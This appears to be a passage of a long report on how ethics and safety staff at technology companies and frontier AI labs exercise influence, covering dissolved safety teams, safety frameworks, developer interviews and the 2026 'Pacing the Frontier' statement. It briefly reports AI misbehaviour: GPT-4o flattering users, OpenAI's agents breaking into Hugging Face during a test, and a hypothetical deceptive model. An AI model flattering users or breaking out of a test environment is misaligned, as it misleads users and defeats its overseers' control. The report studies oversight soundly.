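If persuasion fails, an ethics worker needs either formal authority or a senior manager willing to use theirs. Morgan, a former ethics worker at a large company, said that sometimes no vice-president would defend the team if it got in the way of a launch. One contractor in Widder and colleagues' study had to write software that rounded down a property's coordinates when deciding whether the property qualified for insurance. Rounding could wrongly exclude a house near a boundary, so he suggested a third answer, "check further", for such cases. He had no authority to add it himself, and the client told him she didn't care. His manager threatened to fire him if he did not do the work.

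In a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held at a machine learning conference, several groups said that companies should first ask whether a system ought to exist, and must stop work if the answer is no. They wanted people at many levels, including individual employees, oversight committees and board members, to have a veto that commercial considerations could not override. The participants were a self-selected group designing an imaginary company, so the proposal is untested. A veto held by many people could also block useful products, and managers would have reason to appoint reviewers who seldom used it.

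A few of Ali's participants worked at companies where every project had to start with an impact assessment and a committee had to approve any "sensitive use". They mostly liked the arrangement. Other participants contrasted ethics with security and privacy, where checks were already routine.

In *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, Frimpong (2026) uses "ethics suppression" to describe oversight that formally exists but has little influence on decisions. Managers may sincerely support the review process and still let it lose authority as competition shortens the schedule, whereas in ethics washing a company adopts ethical language mainly to look responsible. Frimpong studied Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft through public documents and reports, which can suggest such a process but can't show what managers intended.

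### Reorganisation and confidentiality

Technology companies often reorganise their teams. James had three bosses during a three-month internship and couldn't find out what earlier staff had tried. Reorganisation is especially damaging to ethics work because influence there depends so much on personal relationships. Someone might spend a year winning an engineering manager's trust, then lose that influence when the manager moves. A security officer who must approve every launch would keep that power whoever was in charge.

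Confidentiality agreements let ethics workers warn managers about a possible scandal, but usually prevent them from telling outsiders. This limits their influence. Rakova and colleagues found that organisations most often acted on responsible AI when journalists or regulators pushed them. Some staff used this in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Companies have good reasons for secrecy, including customers' privacy and the security of their systems, but it also makes these teams harder to study. Ali's team approached more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Only 11 of Rakova's 26 interviewees were recorded, since participants could refuse.

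These refusals also affect the evidence, because people who agreed to talk may have had less to hide, or more to complain about, than those who refused.

### Persons or organisations?

The broadest evidence points to organisational causes. More than 120 of the 161 studies in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* report that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other AI development. Teams are short of staff, and product schedules often leave time for only superficial checks. Many of the studies recruited similar people in the same few countries, mainly the United States, so their findings are not independent. Most also rely on interviews, in which people may prefer to blame their employer for work they failed to do. Nathan and Hyams suspected the same of scientists who explained everything by incentives.

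The review does find personal shortcomings. Even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked training. Some tried to make a model fair to women and men by deleting the column that recorded sex, although other data can reveal sex indirectly. Others ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then chose results that made the model look fair. More authority would not help these people much, although employers are partly responsible for training their staff.

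Research on older technologies shows how an organisation can fail even when individuals know about a danger. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) recall that some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal on the space shuttle Challenger could fail in the cold, but the organisation did not bring that knowledge together in a way that stopped the launch in 1986. They list conditions that let known risks go unaddressed, such as constant rush, weak internal controls and a culture in which nobody wants bad news, and argue that these conditions are widespread in information technology. They reject the idea of existential risk from AI, so they apply these lessons to systems already in use. But the argument would also matter to someone who fears an AI takeover, since a lab might overlook a warning about a deceptive model in the same way.

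Organisations can also wear down the people who raise ethical concerns. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners about bias. Several described what Malone-Gawu calls "ethical fatigue", the strain of repeatedly defending fairness to managers who treat it as impractical or unprofitable. Participant H was tired of raising fairness in meetings that always ended "with KPIs [key performance indicators] and deadlines." Malone-Gawu attributes the fatigue to conflict between people's principles and their employers' incentives, and thinks it can lead them to withdraw, resign or rationalise the conflict.

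This was a supplementary finding from a very small sample, and no one followed the participants over time. Still, it makes indifference harder to interpret. An engineer who seems unconcerned about a risk may never have cared, or may have raised it repeatedly and given up, and an interviewer might not be able to tell which from one meeting. If fatigue is common, working in these companies could have caused some of the indifference that earlier studies found.

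### What carries over to frontier safety teams

Safety teams at frontier labs have advantages that most of these ethics workers lacked. They can be larger and better paid, and some of their leaders work closely with the chief executive or help run the company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because of a disagreement about safety, so safety researchers at Anthropic should not have to explain why safety matters. Safety research can also improve the product, as training with human feedback did at OpenAI, so managers have a reason to fund some of it.

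Safety teams probably face the other constraints on ethics teams in a different form. A safety team needs access to the newest models and enough computing power to test them, just as an ethics team needs engineers' time. Computing power is limited, so safety experiments compete for it with customers and with research on better models. Release dates may be even harder to move when a rival is about to launch. A safety team that is close to the company's leadership also has more to lose by disagreeing with it.

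It is hard to say whether these advantages outweigh the constraints, because nobody has published an interview study of safety teams inside the frontier labs comparable to the studies of ethics workers. The public record consists mostly of disputes, since agreement between safety staff and managers is unlikely to make news.

### OpenAI's dissolved teams and dismissed researchers

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share, citing people familiar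 with the team. In October 2024 the company also broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI.

OpenAI said it was integrating Superalignment's work into its wider research. This can be sensible, because a safety researcher who sits with the people training a model may learn about problems sooner than one in a separate department. Ali's interviewees also wanted to be involved earlier in product development. When Microsoft laid off an ethics team in 2023, an episode Widder also discusses, it similarly said that other staff across the company were continuing the work. But a separate team has its own budget and a leader who can object on its behalf. Once its members report to managers with release dates to meet, they may gain access to the work but lose the freedom to criticise it. To judge the change, an outsider would need to know who now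 sets the safety staff's priorities and whether they still get computing power when a launch is close.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026).

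The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the researchers said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A lab needs rules about sensitive material, since a leak could help criminals or competitors, and safety staff have to follow them too. Either way, the case could make other staff more cautious. Employees who work with outside evaluators have to judge daily how much to disclose, and they now know that a wrong judgement could get them fired. Unless the company clearly explains what they may share, their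 safest choice is to say less.

### What companies promise in writing

Frontier safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies for managing catastrophic risks, could give safety staff some of the formal authority that ethics workers lacked. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

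The gap was widest on governance, which includes who makes decisions, who may challenge them and how the company maintains a culture of attention to risk. The median score was 20%, while a hypothetical company that combined the companies' best practices would have scored 75%. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who made the final decision or could veto it. Only Anthropic gave any detail about a senior executive responsible for risk, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

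These scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more than it promises. Stelling and colleagues accept that vague wording can be practical when the technology is changing quickly. But a safety researcher arguing for a delay is in a much weaker position if the company has promised only to consider one than if its rules require it.

Outside reviewers could check whether companies keep these promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) argues for such reviews, which Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had already committed to commission. Its co-authors include Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. The paper notes that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers, but it also lists self-censorship by employees as a practical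 obstacle.

The studies of ethics workers suggest that staff might hold back because they have signed non-disclosure agreements, depend on the goodwill of the people they would be criticising, or believe that colleagues could recognise them from what they say. Some measures that protect a company's secrets could make staff more reluctant. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies appoint an employee to coordinate the review, and that lawyers might oversee the release of documents. Staff might speak less freely if the coordinator or the lawyers knew who was talking to the reviewers.

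How much a review could achieve also depends on its design. In the most modest version that Homewood and colleagues propose, reviewers look mainly at public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces only that a review took place and does not delay launches to wait for the results. Staff would have no interviews in which to report problems. More ambitious versions include interviews and delay some actions until the company complies with its framework in key areas.

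### The companies' case

Companies can fairly say that their practices have improved since many of these interviews. According to *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, studies before 2022 found that practitioners knew little about tools for checking fairness, whereas more recent ones describe people using and adapting them. Some companies have turned voluntary principles into mandatory checklists and internal audits, and others have created oversight boards with members from several departments. Several of the review's authors work at Microsoft Research, so they are well placed to see such changes but may also be inclined to notice them.

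Frontier labs have also changed course in some documented cases, though the part played by their safety staff is often unclear. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), some expert testers had felt before the launch that something was slightly off, but the company released the update because numerical tests and trials with users looked good. It withdrew the update within days and called the decision to launch a mistake. It also said it would be prepared to block future launches over such concerns, even when the numbers looked good.

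The testers' judgement changed the company's rules only after the public had seen the problem. Ali's interviewees would have predicted the first decision, because the company gave more weight to a metric than to a concern that nobody had put into numbers.

The public record probably makes safety teams look weaker than they are, because their failures are much easier to notice than their successes. If a safety team persuades its colleagues to retrain a model before release, users see only the final version, and the team may not be allowed to describe the earlier one. Companies could correct this by publishing, after a suitable delay, what their safety staff asked for before each major release and which requests managers accepted or refused.

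## How practitioners live with doubts, and when they act on them

An employee who can't stop a launch still has to decide whether to keep working for the company. Many stay while believing that their work may do grave harm. Moral ambivalence means believing both that one's work is good or necessary and that it may be disastrous. It differs from indecision, since a lab researcher who expects AI to cure diseases and also sees a 10% chance that it will kill everyone may be quite sure of both opinions.

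Ambivalence can lead people to turn down a project, redesign a product, object despite the personal consequences, or leave. It can also lead them to look for a way of thinking that lets them carry on exactly as before, and the two responses can sound alike in an interview.

### Hagtvedt's 64 developers

The most detailed account of how developers manage these feelings is *Creating Artificial Intelligence* (Hagtvedt, 2019), a doctoral dissertation in management at Boston College. Hagtvedt interviewed 64 developers of machine learning algorithms and five executives of AI organisations. Hagtvedt first emailed start-ups, then asked participants to suggest colleagues, including some who might think differently. The developers, eight of them women, worked in universities and in companies of many sizes. Hagtvedt also attended a three-day AI conference in Boston in December 2018 to check what the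 interviewees had said about the technology's benefits and dangers.

Hagtvedt used grounded theory, a method in which the researcher builds an explanation from the interviews instead of testing an existing one. She began analyzing the interviews while still conducting them, and changed the questions as patterns appeared. She stopped recruiting when further interviews added nothing new.

The resulting theory starts with the developers' forecasts. All of them found it hard to predict what their systems would do, let alone what would follow. One, whom Hagtvedt calls Lance, compared the work to driving home at night, when a driver sees only as far as the headlights reach. Still, they all expected some good, such as scientific progress and easier lives, and some harm, such as new weapons, faulty or biased systems and lost jobs. These forecasts made them both excited and worried.

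Eighteen developers dealt with the worry by strengthening their positive feelings and keeping the possible harm at a distance. Some thought only about the technical problem in front of them. Bob said fairness and regulation mattered but were probably someone else's job, much as Nathan and Hyams's interviewees did. Sean thought current systems were too primitive to be frightening. Dennis accepted that his research on adaptive robots would help anyone who wanted robot soldiers, but thought science would stop if scientists avoided everything people might misuse. These developers set no limits on their work, and some thought limits would only slow it down.

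The other 46 accepted that both good and harm would come of their work and pictured the harm in detail, which Hagtvedt calls "concretizing". Zack, for example, imagined what a dictator could do with the tools he now knew how to make. This made the developers more worried for a time and also made them feel responsible. They then put limits on their own work, which allowed them to enjoy it again. Hagtvedt calls this "redistribution", because the balance moves from negative feelings towards positive ones, although neither kind disappears. The limits also remind developers of what could happen without them.

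| What the developer limits | What the limit provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of projects | A belief that the work is good | Thomas refused to help count cars in aerial photographs for a defence project |
| What the system can do | Control | Alan made his game-designing program depend on human artists |
| Release of a system nobody fully understands | Control | Steven wanted to be able to reverse-engineer an algorithm if necessary |
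| Data that go into the system | Trust in its quality | Harry wrote a function to reduce bias |
| The developer's own enthusiasm | Trust in its quality | Gary learned to suspect good results and look for mistakes |
| The release process | Trust in its quality | Christopher added checks after seeing a tool fail to recognise a person of colour |

### Better conduct or an easier conscience

Alan is the best example of doubt changing a product. He deliberately slowed his program down so that nobody could use it to replace people. He wanted it to take a month to make a game, because it would have to commission an artist and wait for the reply. Most of the limits in the table are less clearly the result of doubt, since an engineer with no moral worries would also be wise to clean the data, test unusual cases and distrust a result that looks too good. The figure of 46 out of 64, or 72%, is therefore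 a generous estimate of how many developers changed their work because of their conscience.

The 18 who set no limits are also hard to interpret. Hagtvedt first classified them as having no mixed feelings because they seemed unconcerned. After comparing their interviews with the others', she decided they had had mixed feelings but had resolved them. Another researcher might have kept the first classification, since people can name a risk when an interviewer asks, even if it never troubled them.

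The theory also describes a sequence in which worry rises, the developer sets a limit and the worry falls. Hagtvedt had only the developers' accounts as evidence for this order, and leaves testing it to later research. Interviewing the same people every few months for a year would help show whether they feel better after setting a limit or whether calmer people are more likely to set one.

Hagtvedt suggests that developers who set limits feel they have "paid their dues". If so, a limit can both make a product safer and ease a developer's conscience, but not necessarily to the same degree. Someone who has removed some bias from a data set might feel entitled to stop asking whether anyone should build the product. The study can't show how often this happens, and it leaves out developers whose doubts drove them from the field, because Hagtvedt interviewed people who were still in it.

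### Facing the worst or looking away

Safety researchers have a different difficulty because their job is to think about the harm. In February 2023, a visitor to Berkeley, California, formally interviewed fewer than ten people and talked informally with about thirty, most of whom had some connection to alignment. The visitor wrote short vignettes about the experiences of around ten of them, using Shakespearean names, and asked each person to check the result.

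Their attitudes to doom varied widely. Romeo, a graduate who had come for a safety programme, felt he had come home because he was at last among people who took the end of the world seriously. Antony kept returning to scenarios in which disaster was very likely, but each time his thoughts clouded and he turned away, afraid of the state of mind he might end up in if he thought them through. Ajax tried to feel what it would be like if everyone he loved died, because he believed wishful thinking would spoil his work. In Hagtvedt's terms, Antony keeps his distance and Ajax concretizes. But Hagtvedt's developers could relieve their worry by limiting what they built, and Ajax could not, because he was not building the thing he feared.

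Other vignettes describe doubts that people kept to themselves. Othello suspected that a friend's work at an AI lab might contribute to the end of civilisation, but he didn't say so because he wasn't certain and it might have ended the friendship. Taurus had misgivings about Anthropic accepting cloud computing from Google, but didn't mention them to friends who worked there, partly because he might apply for a job himself. Newcomers depend on such friendships. Valentine met several well-known alignment researchers only because a chance conversation had led to a party invitation. The visitor picked vignettes that seemed typical or surprising and filled some gaps with interpretation, so the vignettes show that these attitudes existed but not how common they were.

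Nuclear weapons scientists seem to have been more at ease. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson did fieldwork at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. According to the publisher's description of his 1996 book, *Nuclear Rites*, many of the scientists were Christians deeply convinced that their work was moral, and a number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. MIT News adds that they did not fear the weapons they made, though some Christians suffered when local churches attacked the laboratory in the 1980s. According to MIT Technology Review, overcoming the technical obstacles in a weapons test strengthened the scientists' shared belief that competent people could control the bombs. Frontier AI researchers have had the opposite experience with tests, most obviously when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one. They also seem to talk about the danger more. In a passage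 that the Los Alamos Study Group reproduces, Debra Rosenthal says that scientists at two other weapons laboratories never discussed the ethics of their work, whereas every AI lab employee whom Field and colleagues interviewed reported regular conversations about self-improving AI.

### What the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

A week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, some of these private conversations became public. On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warn that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that AI capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They say that companies and countries are under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow AI development across the whole frontier.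 They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

The signers do not ask any company to slow down now. They also don't say what the tools would be, who would use them or what should trigger their use. One obvious tool would be a reliable way to check that a rival had stopped a training run. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

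This restraint helped to attract signatures. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to slow down. Nate Soares of MIRI thought the wording too soft. He complained that readers would probably take "emerging risks" to mean models that hack other companies, while many signers meant the replacement of humanity. He still called the statement progress.

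*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the list of signatures from the day of publication, has 1,134 entries, of which 867 (76%) give a name and 267 (24%) are anonymous. The entries include 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The number of signatures passed 1,200 the next day, and the developer Simon Willison later cited 1,324. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

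Using employee numbers from LinkedIn, Andrew Trask calculated that on the first evening the signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These figures are rough and don't show how many employees disagreed with the statement, since some may not have seen it and others may have agreed but preferred not to sign.

### The reasons they gave

On the first day, 70 signers, about one in sixteen, had also published a comment. The comments are useful because the signers chose their own words, without an interviewer's questions. However, most commenters wrote under their own names, and their employers and colleagues could read the comments.

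The most common reason was competition. About twenty people said that no company or country could risk slowing down alone, or that the race made everybody less careful. Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, thought competition forced every lab to keep its work on catastrophic risks to a minimum. Few commenters discussed their own employer's part in this, but Swante Scholz, also at Google, wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics".

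About fifteen practitioners mainly wanted to have the option of deliberately slowing AI down, and some of them also mentioned competition. Dawn Song, a vice-president at Meta, thought the world might never need to do so, but that nobody could safely invent a way to do it in the middle of a crisis. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet.

Others described changes in their own work. Alex Cloud of Anthropic had written his own code a year earlier, but now he gave Claude general instructions and let it run the experiments. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early stage of model training at Anthropic, said the models did more of the work every month and that he didn't know where this would stop. Matthew Rahtz, who had tested AI capabilities at Google for three years, called the recent pace a shock.

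Several safety researchers said they were running out of time. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said safety teams had to sprint every few months to prevent new risks and would eventually face a problem they couldn't solve that quickly. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google said researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but not whether it will keep behaving well when it matters.

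A smaller group signed with reservations. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI feared governments with powerful AI, and also regulation that protects established companies. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines thought many proposals for a slowdown would put control of AI in too few hands.

Many of these comments are specific enough to count as concretizing. But while Hagtvedt's developers responded by limiting their own work, none of the 70 commenters said they would do their own job differently. The difference makes sense, because Alan could make sure his own program didn't replace artists, but a researcher who fears a race between companies can't end it by working more slowly.

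### Company support, an earlier letter and a resignation

Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. According to thezvi, OpenAI said that AI development might at some point speed up so much that the world would need to pace it, and Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. In June, Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Most signers were therefore supporting something their employer also supported. Their signatures are still evidence of what they think, but signing probably took less courage than the subject might suggest. The quarter who signed anonymously may have feared their managers, or may not have wanted strangers to know their names.

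An earlier letter had been more awkward for the companies. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned that AI posed grave risks, as Verma and Tiku, in *Current and former AI employees warn of the technology’s dangers*, reported. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, they listed dangers from growing inequality to human extinction, and made four demands:

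- Companies should not use contracts to stop people criticising them over risks.
- Staff should have an anonymous way to report concerns.
- Companies should allow open criticism.
- Companies should not punish people who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

The 2024 signers wanted protection for people who act on their doubts, and a company could have met all four of their demands by itself. No company could provide what the 2026 signers wanted, which was an arrangement between countries.

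Jacob Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" as an Anthropic employee and publicly resigned about six weeks later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Coxon had spent three years researching model training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Coxon thought that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but raced anyway because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Coxon urged lab researchers to consider whether to keep working because AI was "happening anyway" or to demand different conditions.

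Two colleagues publicly agreed with much of this and did not resign. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that employees were more worried the more senior they were. If Coxon and Hubinger agree about the danger, their different jobs may explain why one left and the other stayed. Hubinger works on preventing the catastrophe, whereas Coxon worked on training, so the argument that a worried person can do more good inside a lab applies more easily to Hubinger.

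### Acting, or asking others to act

Some evidence suggests that concern at the labs was turning into action. Thirteen people signed the 2024 letter, and about a hundred times as many signed the 2026 statement, including senior scientists from rival companies. Some went further than the statement. In September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He favoured voluntary steps to slow down as well as binding rules. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated what their models had done in tests. Nolan attributes the pauses partly to the statement. But Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI's pause, and he was already describing that pause within two days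 of the statement's publication.

The signers also appear to have been asking governments to act while the work continued. OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August, a month after the statement appeared, it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. In early September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws suggested in response that the labs need not wait for Washington. Their letter, published by the New York State Assembly (2026), called on all frontier labs to agree immediately on a framework for pacing development. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, had also said when he signed that he wanted labs to start designing such arrangements before the government became involved. Other signers pointed out that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors,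 makes this difficult.

How much the labs could do alone depends on what each of them wants. Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does. Suppose two labs each value the outcome at 6 if both slow down and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Racing is better in either case (8 instead of 6, or 2 instead of 0), so both race and get 2. A statement of good intentions would not change this, so they would need an agreement with penalties and a way to detect cheating.

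The best choice changes if the labs are so worried about an uncontrolled system that racing ahead alone is worth only 5. Slowing down is then better if the other lab slows down (6 instead of 5), but racing is still better if the other lab races (2 instead of 0). Each lab wants to do whatever the other does, so it matters a great deal whether each knows what the other would prefer. Schulman and Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, both said they had signed partly to create this kind of common knowledge. If the labs' leaders are as frightened as Marks believes, the second set of numbers may be closer to the truth, and more than a thousand signatures could help them slow down. Labs would still want to check that their rivals had slowed down, which requires the tools the signers asked for.

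Asking for those tools is therefore a reasonable way to act on a fear of racing, but the signers gave up very little and their employers remained free to continue. A commenter on thezvi's post argued that open letters from employees work when they put pressure on management, as in 2023, when OpenAI's staff demanded that the board bring Altman back. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, replied that public statements from credible people make it politically safer for officials to act. Employees could do both. If governments or the labs produce a workable agreement and one company refuses to join, its staff will be able to cite the company's own endorsement, and could threaten to leave, as Coxon did without waiting for an agreement.
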